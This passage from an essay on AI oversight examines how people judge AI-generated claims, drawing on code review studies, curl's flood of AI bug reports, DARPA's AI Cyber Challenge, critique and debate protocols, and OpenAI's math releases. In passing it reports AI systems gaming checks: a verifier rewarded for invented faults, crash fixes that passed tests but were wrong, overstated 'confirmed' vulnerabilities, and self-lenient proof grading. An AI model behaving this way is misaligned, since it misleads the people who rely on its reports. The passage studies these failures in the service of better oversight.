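Outside OpenAI, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied about 54,000 comments that AI tools had left on pull requests in 342 open-source Python projects. They counted about 71% as useful, meaning that a person had marked the comment as resolved or said that the problem was fixed. This measure is generous, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing anything. When developers replied to unresolved comments, they most often explained that the suggestion was wrong or that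 the code was deliberately written that way. The best predictor of a resolved comment was a concrete suggestion for new code. Such comments are easier to act on and may also be easier to judge.

### When code output doubles

Judging claims can save time on each program, but people may still have too much to review. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

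| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals as before. A silent approval may mean that the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing, or that they barely looked.

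In the oversight proposals, a model finds the faults and a person judges them. At this company, automated review partly replaced human reviewers. Nearly a third of pull requests ended up with no human reviewer, so the author was the only person who could judge the AI's comments. By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But these measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company also had many new projects and gave developers unlimited AI budgets, so other companies may have had different results.

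OpenAI reported in 2026 that its weekly number of pull requests had more than doubled since the fourth quarter of 2025, and that review can quickly become the bottleneck. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined open-source AI research projects and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand changed lines, on both AI-written and other code. The evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code needs more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, but about 20% more time between the first human review and the merge.

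*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 responses, about 9% of those invited. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 54% said that AI review missed some important issues at least half the time, 35% said that it made inaccurate comments that often, and 28% said that its comments were difficult or slow to verify that often.

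The 28% figure mildly supports the argument, because most respondents ran into hard-to-verify comments less than half the time. But it depends on their own impressions, and a developer who wrongly accepts a plausible comment will remember it as easy to check. One interviewee described such a case, in which people changed the code to follow a comment that looked reasonable but made no sense, and introduced problems.

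Most respondents thought AI had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). But those who used it for review reported, on average, slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. Newman and colleagues think this may be because heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI review.

Of the developers surveyed, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking whether a change solved the right problem. An AI reviewer can help less with that question if it lacks information about what the author was trying to do. Asking the author may not settle it either, since about half of respondents said authors had become less able to explain or justify their changes.

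## Security bug reports to open-source projects

An open-source project can't limit the number of claims it receives, as OpenAI could with its own code reviewer, because anyone on the internet can report a security flaw and the maintainers have to judge the report. An unusually well documented example of what happens when these reports become easy to write is curl, a tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. It has an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the reports the project receives.

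### How false alarms ended curl's bug bounty

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay for reports of security flaws. curl started one in April 2019 through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. By July 2025, the program had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each.

That month, in *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) described how the programme was failing. curl had received about two reports a week in 2025. About 20% were "AI slop", worthless reports evidently written by a language model, and he suspected that AI had been used in many of the other bad ones. Only about 5% of the year's reports had identified genuine vulnerabilities, a much lower share than in earlier years.

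Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on the security team for perhaps 30 minutes each, and sometimes up to three hours. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he said some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, so one bad report could use up their time for the week.

Suppose that 3.5 people spend an hour each on a report. If 5% of reports are valid, the team judges 20 reports for every real vulnerability, which takes

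3.5 hours ÷ 0.05 = 70 hours.

Of those 70 hours, 66.5 are spent on the 19 reports that do not describe vulnerabilities. The total falls to 30 hours if three people each spend 30 minutes on each report, and rises to 240 if four people each spend three hours. The person who sends a report may have spent a few minutes with a chatbot. At the average payment, a report with a 5% chance of being right was worth about $55 to its sender.

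On 26 January 2026, Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the programme would stop on 31 January. He told the Swedish electronics news site etn.se (*cURL removes bug bounties*) that the team had to slow the flood of reports "in order not to drown". In a notice quoted by TechRadar (*Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*), the project blamed the incentive to "make up" problems in bad faith. Stenberg had warned the previous July that ending the payments might not be enough, since many reporters seemed to believe they were helping.

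### AI-assisted reports that the maintainers wanted

In one week of September 2025, curl received both good and bad AI-assisted reports. Two were slop reports whose demonstration code did not use curl. Several others were "super accurate" and detailed, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 19, 2025*, and most of these came from Joshua Rogers, a researcher who searches for bugs with AI tools.

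By 17 October, the maintainers had worked through 809 potential issues from two AI-powered tools, ZeroPath and Aisle, including those Rogers had reported. About 15% were real problems, which they fixed, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, or roughly 120 fixes. That share is only three times the 5% that had left the team in despair, and it counts ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. Yet the maintainers wanted to keep working with Rogers and to use the tools routinely.

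The difference is probably how easily a maintainer can check each claim. Stenberg later credited AI code analysers with noticing when code contradicts the comment beside it or a protocol's specification, and with usually explaining the fault clearly. A maintainer can check such a claim by comparing two short passages. If a report claims only vaguely that some part of curl is unsafe, she has nothing to compare, and to reject it she has to satisfy herself that no input could cause the problem, which is close to auditing that part of the code.

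If curl had refused all AI-assisted reports, it would therefore have missed real findings. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, noted that two of the six reports in one week of December 2025 were clearly slop, but that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

### Failures that a machine can replay

A *reproducer* is a script or input that consistently makes a program fail, so people can use it to check a claimed flaw. In his guide for people who report vulnerabilities, Stenberg explains that a report without a reproducer leaves the maintainers to build one. They need it to understand the fault and test the fix.

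DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams' AI systems searched open-source projects, including curl, for 63 planted flaws, running for about 143 hours without human help. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. The organisers could then check the claim by running the program on that input instead of reading an argument about the code.

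The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA counts 18 real, unplanted flaws that the systems also found, while Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25 in *SoK*, a study of the contest.

The planted flaws were not especially hard to find. Stenberg (2025), in *AIxCC curl details*, called the ones in curl "rather straight forward". Zhang, Park and their co-authors found 34 of the 63 flaws with *fuzzing*, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs until something breaks.

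The contest also tested how well the systems could judge other people's claims. The organisers sent out 13 warnings in the format that code-scanning tools use, eight of them valid and five false. Three teams mainly accepted a warning when they already had an input that caused a matching failure, and 14 of their 16 verdicts were right. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's opinion got 19 of 26 right. The teams that relied on failure-causing inputs were therefore more accurate in this small sample.

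Both of the wrong verdicts in the first group came from one team, which had matched real failures to false warnings. A crash proves that the program has a fault, but the judge still has to check that it is the fault in the claim. The three teams also had no way to declare a warning false, because failing to find a crashing input doesn't prove that none exists. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried each input once wrongly discarded inputs that triggered it. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default.

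Replaying the input is much weaker evidence that a fault is fixed, since a fix has to work for every input. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the inputs that triggered the planted flaws and asked it to fix them. Twenty of 53 fixes passed every automatic check, but two human reviewers found them wrong. Some only suppressed the crash, and others changed what the program did. The agent used a model from early 2025, so newer models may do better.

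### Better reports, and more of them

In autumn 2026, Stenberg wrote that the slop had been "practically gone" from curl's reports since the spring. Building a reproducer used to be difficult for reporters, but he says it now takes "a prompt or two". Ending the bounty may have helped, but AI models improved over the same months, so the two causes are hard to separate.

The number of reports kept rising after the payments stopped, so money was evidently not the only motive for reporting. On one Thursday in May 2026, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as in two months in 2024, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Stenberg (2026) reported in *The pressure* that by the end of that month curl was averaging more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

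Most of the claims were still not vulnerabilities. In May, the maintainers received a scan of curl by Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Several people spent a number of hours checking them and found that only one was a vulnerability. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, apparently using OpenAI's models, spent a week on curl and produced 22 issues. The team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, wrote about the findings.

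The most informative batch arrived on 5 November 2026 from OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. It contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers, and the maintainers reached a first verdict on all of them within days:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

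The last report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described. But in 41 of the 45 cases, the scanner had found a fault that needed fixing. The maintainers still had to decide which of these faults posed a security risk. The team had also recently adopted a stricter standard for minor vulnerabilities, which lowered the number it confirmed.

If every report in 2025 had needed a reproducer, a machine could have discarded the reports whose reproducer did not run. In the best case, only real vulnerabilities would have remained, and the team would have spent 3.5 hours on each instead of 70. The November batch suggests a smaller saving. It had five vulnerabilities in 45 reports, so the team judges nine reports for each vulnerability, which takes 31.5 hours at 3.5 hours per report. Most of that time is still useful, since about seven of the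 nine reports describe ordinary bugs. If those bugs count too, the team spends 3.8 hours per real fault. The comparison is rough because the batch came from a capable AI system and not from the general public, and because a good reproducer may also shorten the 3.5 hours.

Judging severity can take much longer than judging whether a fault exists. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug but decided that it was not a vulnerability, because it could cause harm only under a series of very unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles disputes about entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. MITRE contacted curl in February 2026, asked for its reasons again in May and June, and finally agreed with curl on 24 June. Everyone accepted throughout that the bug was real. By contrast, when a report of a serious flaw arrived on 15 September 2026 with everything needed to reproduce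 it, the team confirmed the flaw within hours.

Correct claims also take time to handle. For each confirmed vulnerability, Stenberg's work includes writing a patch, finding when the fault entered the code and writing a detailed public advisory. According to Stenberg, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, as many as the bounty had paid for in its first six years. The maintainers were so exhausted that they refused all vulnerability reports in July, a break that Stenberg (2026) called possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October, they have asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg concedes that this doesn't reduce the work per report and that attackers can learn of minor flaws slightly earlier.

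### Making false alarms costly to the reporter

A project could ask each reporter for a deposit and return it if the report is valid. If *p* is the chance that a report is valid, sending it pays only when

*p* × reward > (1 − *p*) × deposit.

If the reward is $1,100 and a report has a 5% chance of being right, submitting it loses money on average when the deposit is above about $58. An honest newcomer with a one-in-three chance of being right would still gain about $330 on average with a $58 deposit, but she would need $58 to spare and would lose it two times out of three.

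The deposit has a worse effect without a bounty, because the reward is now zero and the same newcomer loses an average of $39 for trying to help. Stenberg thought a refundable fee would probably slow down bad reports, but considered it rather hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it.

It is also unclear who should get the deposit back. Before the November batch, about 43% of curl's 2026 reports described what the team calls "just a bug". These reporters had found a real fault but misjudged its severity, a mistake that Stenberg says both people and AI models make. Keeping their deposits would punish them for useful work.

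HackerOne's reputation system lowers a user's score when a project closes a report as "not applicable", but a user with no reputation to protect can open a new account the next week. Bans fail for the same reason. A project could instead read reports from people with a good record first. At curl, however, most reports come from people who have never reported anything to the project before, so most reports would go to the back of the queue. The project has also tried deterrence. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes its warning that it will ban and publicly ridicule people who waste its time, but a careful beginner who uses her own name has more to fear from that than somebody with a disposable account.

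A limit on reports per person is just as easy to evade with new accounts, and it would restrict the honest reporters who find the most bugs, such as Rogers. A limit on all reports, like curl's pause in July, protects the maintainers but delays true claims along with false ones. If someone had found September's serious flaw at the start of July, the team might not have seen the report for a month.

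DARPA's contest used a gentler penalty that depended on each team's accuracy. A team lost almost none of its score on a task if 90% of its submissions were accurate, 6% if 50% were, and 13% if 40% were. This allowed for honest mistakes but discouraged mass guessing. The security company Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalties and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Such a rule needs a fixed set of participants who each submit many claims, because someone reporting a flaw for the first time has no record from which to calculate accuracy.

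Requiring a reproducer is fairer to newcomers in one respect, because the script's result doesn't depend on who wrote it. However, it excludes people who can see a flaw in the code but can't trigger it. Three of DARPA's finalists built their systems to repair some flaws without a triggering input, since a flaw can be obvious from the code but hard to trigger.

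## Mathematical proofs: judging one alleged gap

An ordinary written proof can't be run like a program, so a claim that it contains an error seldom comes with a reproducer, but it may come with a witness, such as a counterexample. If a 50-page proof relies on the statement that every odd number above 1 is prime, a critic only has to write 9 = 3 × 3, and the judge can settle the matter without reading the other pages. A gap is harder to judge, because when a critic objects that one line doesn't follow from the line before it, the disputed line may still be true.

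Marro and colleagues designed their method for comparing AI models around both kinds of objection. They expect people to become unable to write questions hard enough for the best models, or to check the answers. In their method, models therefore write the questions, answer them and look for faults in each other's answers, while people judge only the disputed faults.

### Three kinds of claim

The method needs what Marro and colleagues call a *witness-admitting domain*, a type of task in which wrong answers have witnesses that a judge can check using only a short excerpt of the answer. In mathematics, the witness may be a counterexample to a lemma (an intermediate result), a slip in the algebra or a contradiction between two lines. Subjective questions lack such witnesses, and so do claims that something exists when the proof doesn't construct it.

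A critic can make three kinds of claim:

- *Incorrectness*: the answer contains a specific error.
- *Ill-posedness*: the question itself is at fault, for example because it leaves out a condition that changes the answer.
- *Obscurity*: the answer leaves out or blurs something so important that a judge can't check it with reasonable effort. The critic has to identify the gap, such as a major claim without any justification or a symbol without a definition.

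A critic can make an obscurity claim when an answer omits a justification it needs. Without such claims, a model could win by leaving out the hard part of every proof. Suppose an answer depends on a lemma that it states without proof. If the lemma is false but hard to refute, the critic has no counterexample to offer, and the judge would have to do the research herself to decide whether the lemma holds. Under the obscurity rule, she only has to see that the lemma needs a proof and that the answer doesn't give one. The model therefore loses unless it writes out the hard steps.

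Under this rule, a correct answer loses if its writer skipped too much. An upheld obscurity claim, unlike an upheld counterexample, therefore doesn't show that the answer is wrong. The verdict also depends on the judge, because a step that is obvious to a specialist may not be obvious to anyone else. And somebody still has to find the gap, so the rule doesn't help with arguments whose error nobody can locate.

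### How an answer survives

The protocol works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer to it.
2. The other models look for faults in the question and in that answer. A single upheld critique removes the question.
3. Another model answers the question. If it gives up, it loses.
4. The question's author either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or writes a critique of it.
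5. The two models may debate the critique for up to five turns each, and either can concede.
6. The models not involved in the dispute judge the critique. If they all agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, a person decides.
7. The answerer loses if the verdict upholds a claim of incorrectness or obscurity. If it upholds a claim of ill-posedness, the question drops out and nobody wins.

An answer is *critique-resilient* if no critic produces a claim of incorrectness or obscurity that the judge upholds within a fixed budget of effort. This standard replaces correctness in the usual sense. An answer can survive weak critics and fail against strong ones, so Marro and colleagues suggest running stronger critics on the old questions as models improve.

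One dispute concerned two ways of measuring the size of an operator, which is roughly an infinite matrix. If the operator's only non-zero eigenvalues (numbers that characterise it) are 3 and 4, its Hilbert–Schmidt norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and its trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7. The answer gave the Hilbert–Schmidt formula but labelled it the trace norm. A judge who looks up the two definitions can settle this claim without reading the rest of the answer. The answerer conceded, and five of the six judging models upheld the claim. The sixth, GPT-3.5, voted for the answerer despite describing the critique as valid in its explanation, so the dispute went to a person.

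From the wins and losses, the method estimates a strength for each model and a difficulty for each question. The chance that an answer survives is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(strength − difficulty)).

A model whose strength equals the difficulty has an even chance, and a model two units stronger has an 88% chance.

### What the experiment found

Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question for the other seven in each of 44 fields of mathematics, making 352 questions.

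| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Pairs of a question and an answerer | 2,464 |
| Pairs whose question survived criticism | 1,897 |
| Answers given to those questions | 1,819 |
| Answers that the question's author accepted | 1,201 |
| Answers that the author challenged | 618 |
| Challenges that went to a person | 44 |

Most of the questions that failed came from weak models. Only 8 of GPT-3.5's 44 questions passed, while all 44 questions from each of the four strongest models passed.

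The human judges held master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science. They could use any tool, including language models, and could skip questions outside their competence. They spent about 90 hours, or about half an hour per claim, on 186 claims on which the models disagreed, including claims about the questions and claims from earlier trials. At half an hour each, checking all 1,819 answers would have taken about 900 hours, and a full audit of a difficult answer probably takes longer than half an hour.

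Marro and colleagues then used GPT-5.4, which is stronger than any of the eight models, to grade both the answers and the critiques. The share of correct answers ranged from 15.7% for GPT-3.5, the weakest model, to 99% for the strongest. The share of critique verdicts that GPT-5.4 agreed with ranged only from 88% to 96%, and was 95.3% for GPT-3.5. Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

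They also replaced the human final judges with each model in turn. The ranking of the eight answerers either stayed the same or had one pair of neighbours swapped, even when the judge was as weak as GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The original ranking also broadly matched the models' results in three mathematics competitions, which makes it plausible.

### How much the figures prove

Part of the gap between 15.7% and 95.3% arises because guessing works much better for judging answers than for solving problems. A model that guesses will almost never solve a problem in algebraic geometry, but it will agree with GPT-5.4 about half the time on whether an answer is right, and more often if it always gives the more common verdict. The order reverses for the best answerer, which got 99% of its answers right, while no model's critiques agreed with GPT-5.4 more than 96% of the time. These figures assume that GPT-5.4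 was right. If it and the models it graded all miss the same error, the wrong answer counts as correct.

The stable ranking is weak evidence for a similar reason. People saw only the claims on which the judging models disagreed, which were 44 of the 1,897 results (about 2%), so replacing the people could change very little. If all six judging models made the same mistake, no person had a chance to correct it.

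False alarms were also rare in this experiment. Question authors won 671 times, including 78 times when the other model gave no answer. The other 593 wins were upheld challenges, out of 618 challenges in total, or 96%. If those verdicts were right, a judge that upheld every challenge would have been right 96% of the time. At curl in 2025, where about 5% of reports described real vulnerabilities, the same judge would have been wrong about 95% of the time. The experiment therefore gives little information about how well weak judges reject false alarms.

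Concessions may have made the judging even easier. Judges were instructed to treat an answerer's concession as confirmation of the claim, and a weak model can recognise a concession without following the mathematics.

Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.23%. The share was 14.5% to 18.3% in pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4% in pairs of answers from the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that missed errors become rarer as the models improve.

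That may be true, but contradictions reveal only some of the misses. Two models that make the same mistake agree, and two flawed proofs of a true theorem don't contradict each other. Several of the published sample questions ask for proofs. Many of the samples resemble exercises for graduate students, so a specialist could have audited the answers in full. That would have tested the method better than a stronger model's opinion, though it would have been much more expensive.

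### Paying a critic only for real faults

Marro and colleagues used existing models as critics. Shao and colleagues trained their own for DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, and their first reward for it paid even for invented faults. This critic, or *verifier*, had to list the faults in a proof and then score it: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Experts had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. Provided that the verifier used the right format, its reward was at first

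1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|.

This formula doesn't include the list of faults. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because its fourth step assumes the conclusion. A verifier that also gives the proof 0, but reports a division by zero in the second step, which contains no division, still receives the full reward of 1. It may have guessed the score from something superficial, such as the proof's style.

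Shao and colleagues added a second model, trained on experts' grades of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the listed faults exist and whether they justify the score, a step called *meta-verification*. The new reward is the old one multiplied by the second model's grade. If that grade is 0, as it should be for the invented division by zero, the new reward is also 0.

The average grade of the verifier's reports on a separate set of proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. The grades came from the second model, which the verifier had been trained to get high grades from, so some of the improvement could come from alleged faults that the second model accepts but that aren't real. Experts could grade the new reports to measure how much of it does.

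The second check also helped with a model's leniency towards its own work. When the model wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward to

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

A model that writes a worthless proof now gets 0.24 if it reports the faults accurately and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing any faults before it submits the proof.

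In later rounds of training, Shao and colleagues labeled proofs automatically but allowed for undecided cases. They gave a proof a low score only if enough separate reports gave it that score and a majority of checks confirmed the faults those reports found. If checks confirmed some faults but too few reports qualified, they discarded the proof or sent it to experts.

On competition problems, a proof that passed many checks was usually right. Experts judged that the finished model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and all of these solutions had passed 64 separate checks by the model. But competition problems have known solutions, while a proof at the edge of research can depend on a long series of specialised results. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026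 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

### Proofs that a machine can audit

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write a proof so explicitly that a computer can check every step. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code. The computer has then audited the whole proof, so no critic needs to search for a false step. A failed check is less informative, because the error may be in the translation into Lean rather than in the original argument.

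Translation takes the most effort. Marro and colleagues point out that turning an ordinary proof into a formal one is often more work than writing the original. AI models are changing this. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model needed about 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*.

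Even a perfect check doesn't show that the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement that *a* − *b* is at least 0 for all natural numbers *a* and *b* is therefore true in Lean, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A reader who takes the minus sign in its usual sense will think Lean has confirmed something false.

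A critic can expose this mismatch with a simple example, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. This resembles what Marro and colleagues call a claim of ill-posedness, because the fault is in the statement, not the proof. But someone has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, and in research mathematics those definitions can be long.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, mostly written by an unreleased AI model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Infobae reported in late November that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof (*OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*,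 2026).

For the results in the release that had a Lean proof, readers mainly had to check the formal statement and whether it matched the manuscript. For the others, they had to rely on OpenAI's checks or find the faults themselves. OpenAI had helped to formalise the proofs of the ten results in its earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in Lean, and had taken responsibility for their correctness. This time it warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

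The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. A wrong sign is close to the easiest kind of claimed error to judge, because the judge can check it by redoing one line of algebra. To see that it undermines all three manuscripts, however, she must also know which results depend on that line. According to the blogger thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), none of the three had a Lean proof. A Lean proof of the same argument would have failed at the wrong sign.

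OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and dependencies, and updating a citation (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, the withdrawals are little evidence of how well outsiders can find errors in such a large release.

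Thezvi argued soon after the release that OpenAI's checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found many more if it weren't. The strength of this argument depends on how closely they had looked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of the manuscripts without Lean proofs contain a serious error and that readers have so far caught a tenth of the flawed ones. By the formula from the first section, 18.4% of the remaining manuscripts are flawed.

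Close reading appears to have been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, Infobae reported, and he expected acceptance by mathematicians to take time. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that had no Lean proof.

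Some manuscripts were too obscure to check at all. In an article republished as Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, described a senior colleague who tried to read the release's solution to one of his favourite problems. He said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it in the bin. Under the rules that Marro and colleagues use, a critic could point to the missing explanations and the manuscript would fail. A public release has no such rule. If a reader gives up without reporting an error, the manuscript stays online as if it had passed a check.

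Lee also asked ChatGPT about the release, and ChatGPT dismissed at least one prominent result as a serious hallucination. This dismissal, like the vague reports to curl, gives a judge no particular step to check.

### When the formal proof and the paper differ

The Navier–Stokes solution, which OpenAI had announced a month before the 722 manuscripts, shows that even a result with a Lean proof can need close reading. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compares the Lean code with the written proof and reports that the two don't match. In Lemma 8.6, for instance, the written proof states a stronger estimate than the Lean code proves. The successful Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

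The result may still be true. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem but the paper contains something else. OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can check the final formal statement. But to build on Lemma 8.6, she needs to know that the paper's version holds, which the Lean code doesn't establish. The team's claim about the lemma is much easier to judge than the whole proof, because the judge can compare the written estimate with the formal one.

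A more serious dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in a mathematically rigorous sense, which is one part of another famous prize problem. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who later released the Lean code. In the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence. He quotes the official description of the prize problem, which rules out this form unless further results accompany it.

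To assess the proof, the committee mainly checks that the Lean code agrees with the claims in ordinary language, according to Woit's later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. Woit can still be right if that check succeeds, because he objects to OpenAI's description of the result as part of the prize problem. To judge his objection, a mathematician has to compare the formal theorem with the prize rules. She needs to know enough Yang–Mills theory to recognise which kind of existence the theorem establishes, but she doesn't have to read all 1,147 pages.

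## The debate proposal: narrowing a dispute to one checkable step

Some claimed errors are too hard to judge even after a critic has located them. Suppose a proof runs to thousands of pages and uses mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice, an AI system, claims the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob, another AI system, replies that the lemma follows directly from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't know what most of the words in the lemma mean, so knowing where to look hasn't helped her much.

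This example comes from *AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), the OpenAI paper that proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Their solution is to let Alice and Bob keep arguing. Each exchange must narrow the dispute, until it reaches a step simple enough for the judge to check herself.

### The rules of the game

A debate works as follows:

1. Both debaters receive a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
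2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains exactly as much reward as the loser loses.

The debaters learn by playing against copies of themselves, as the best Go programs do. After training, a model can answer questions without debating. People don't have to judge every training debate, because a second model can learn to predict their verdicts.

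The proposal rests on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs only one fact that contradicts it. If the claim is true, honest answers win more often and training favours them. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test separately in each setting.

Unlike in debating contests, debaters don't have to defend a position they think is false. They also don't need to answer everything the opponent said, because showing that one of the opponent's arguments is false is enough to win.

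### Why the judge can hear only one line of argument

Suppose a judge is deciding where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the fast passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side gives up because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge feeling sure isn't enough to end it, since she may have felt sure about Bali before she heard about the passport.

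The debaters leave out most of what matters to the choice, such as beaches, prices and the weather in February. If each of four turns has ten sensible things to say, there are 10,000 possible debates, and the judge hears only one of them.

One debate can still be good evidence about the other 9,999. If Alaska is the best choice, Alice has a good reply to every objection. Bob wants to win, so he picks the objection he thinks is hardest to answer. When Alice answers it, the judge has reason to believe she could have answered the easier ones too. If Alaska is a bad choice, at least one objection has no good answer, and a strong opponent will find it.

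For this to work, the debaters must stick to their arguments. If Alice hears about Bali and switches her answer from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses. Otherwise she could keep changing her answer, and the judge would have to hear everything.

Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't tell which moves were good, but he can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player. But if one player is far weaker, winning is weak evidence that the winner's moves were sound. Similarly, a debater who is much stronger than her opponent may get away with lies that he can't refute. Irving and colleagues therefore suggest using the same model for both sides. This makes the debaters equally strong, but both may overlook the same objection.

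### Counting primes with four choices and one check

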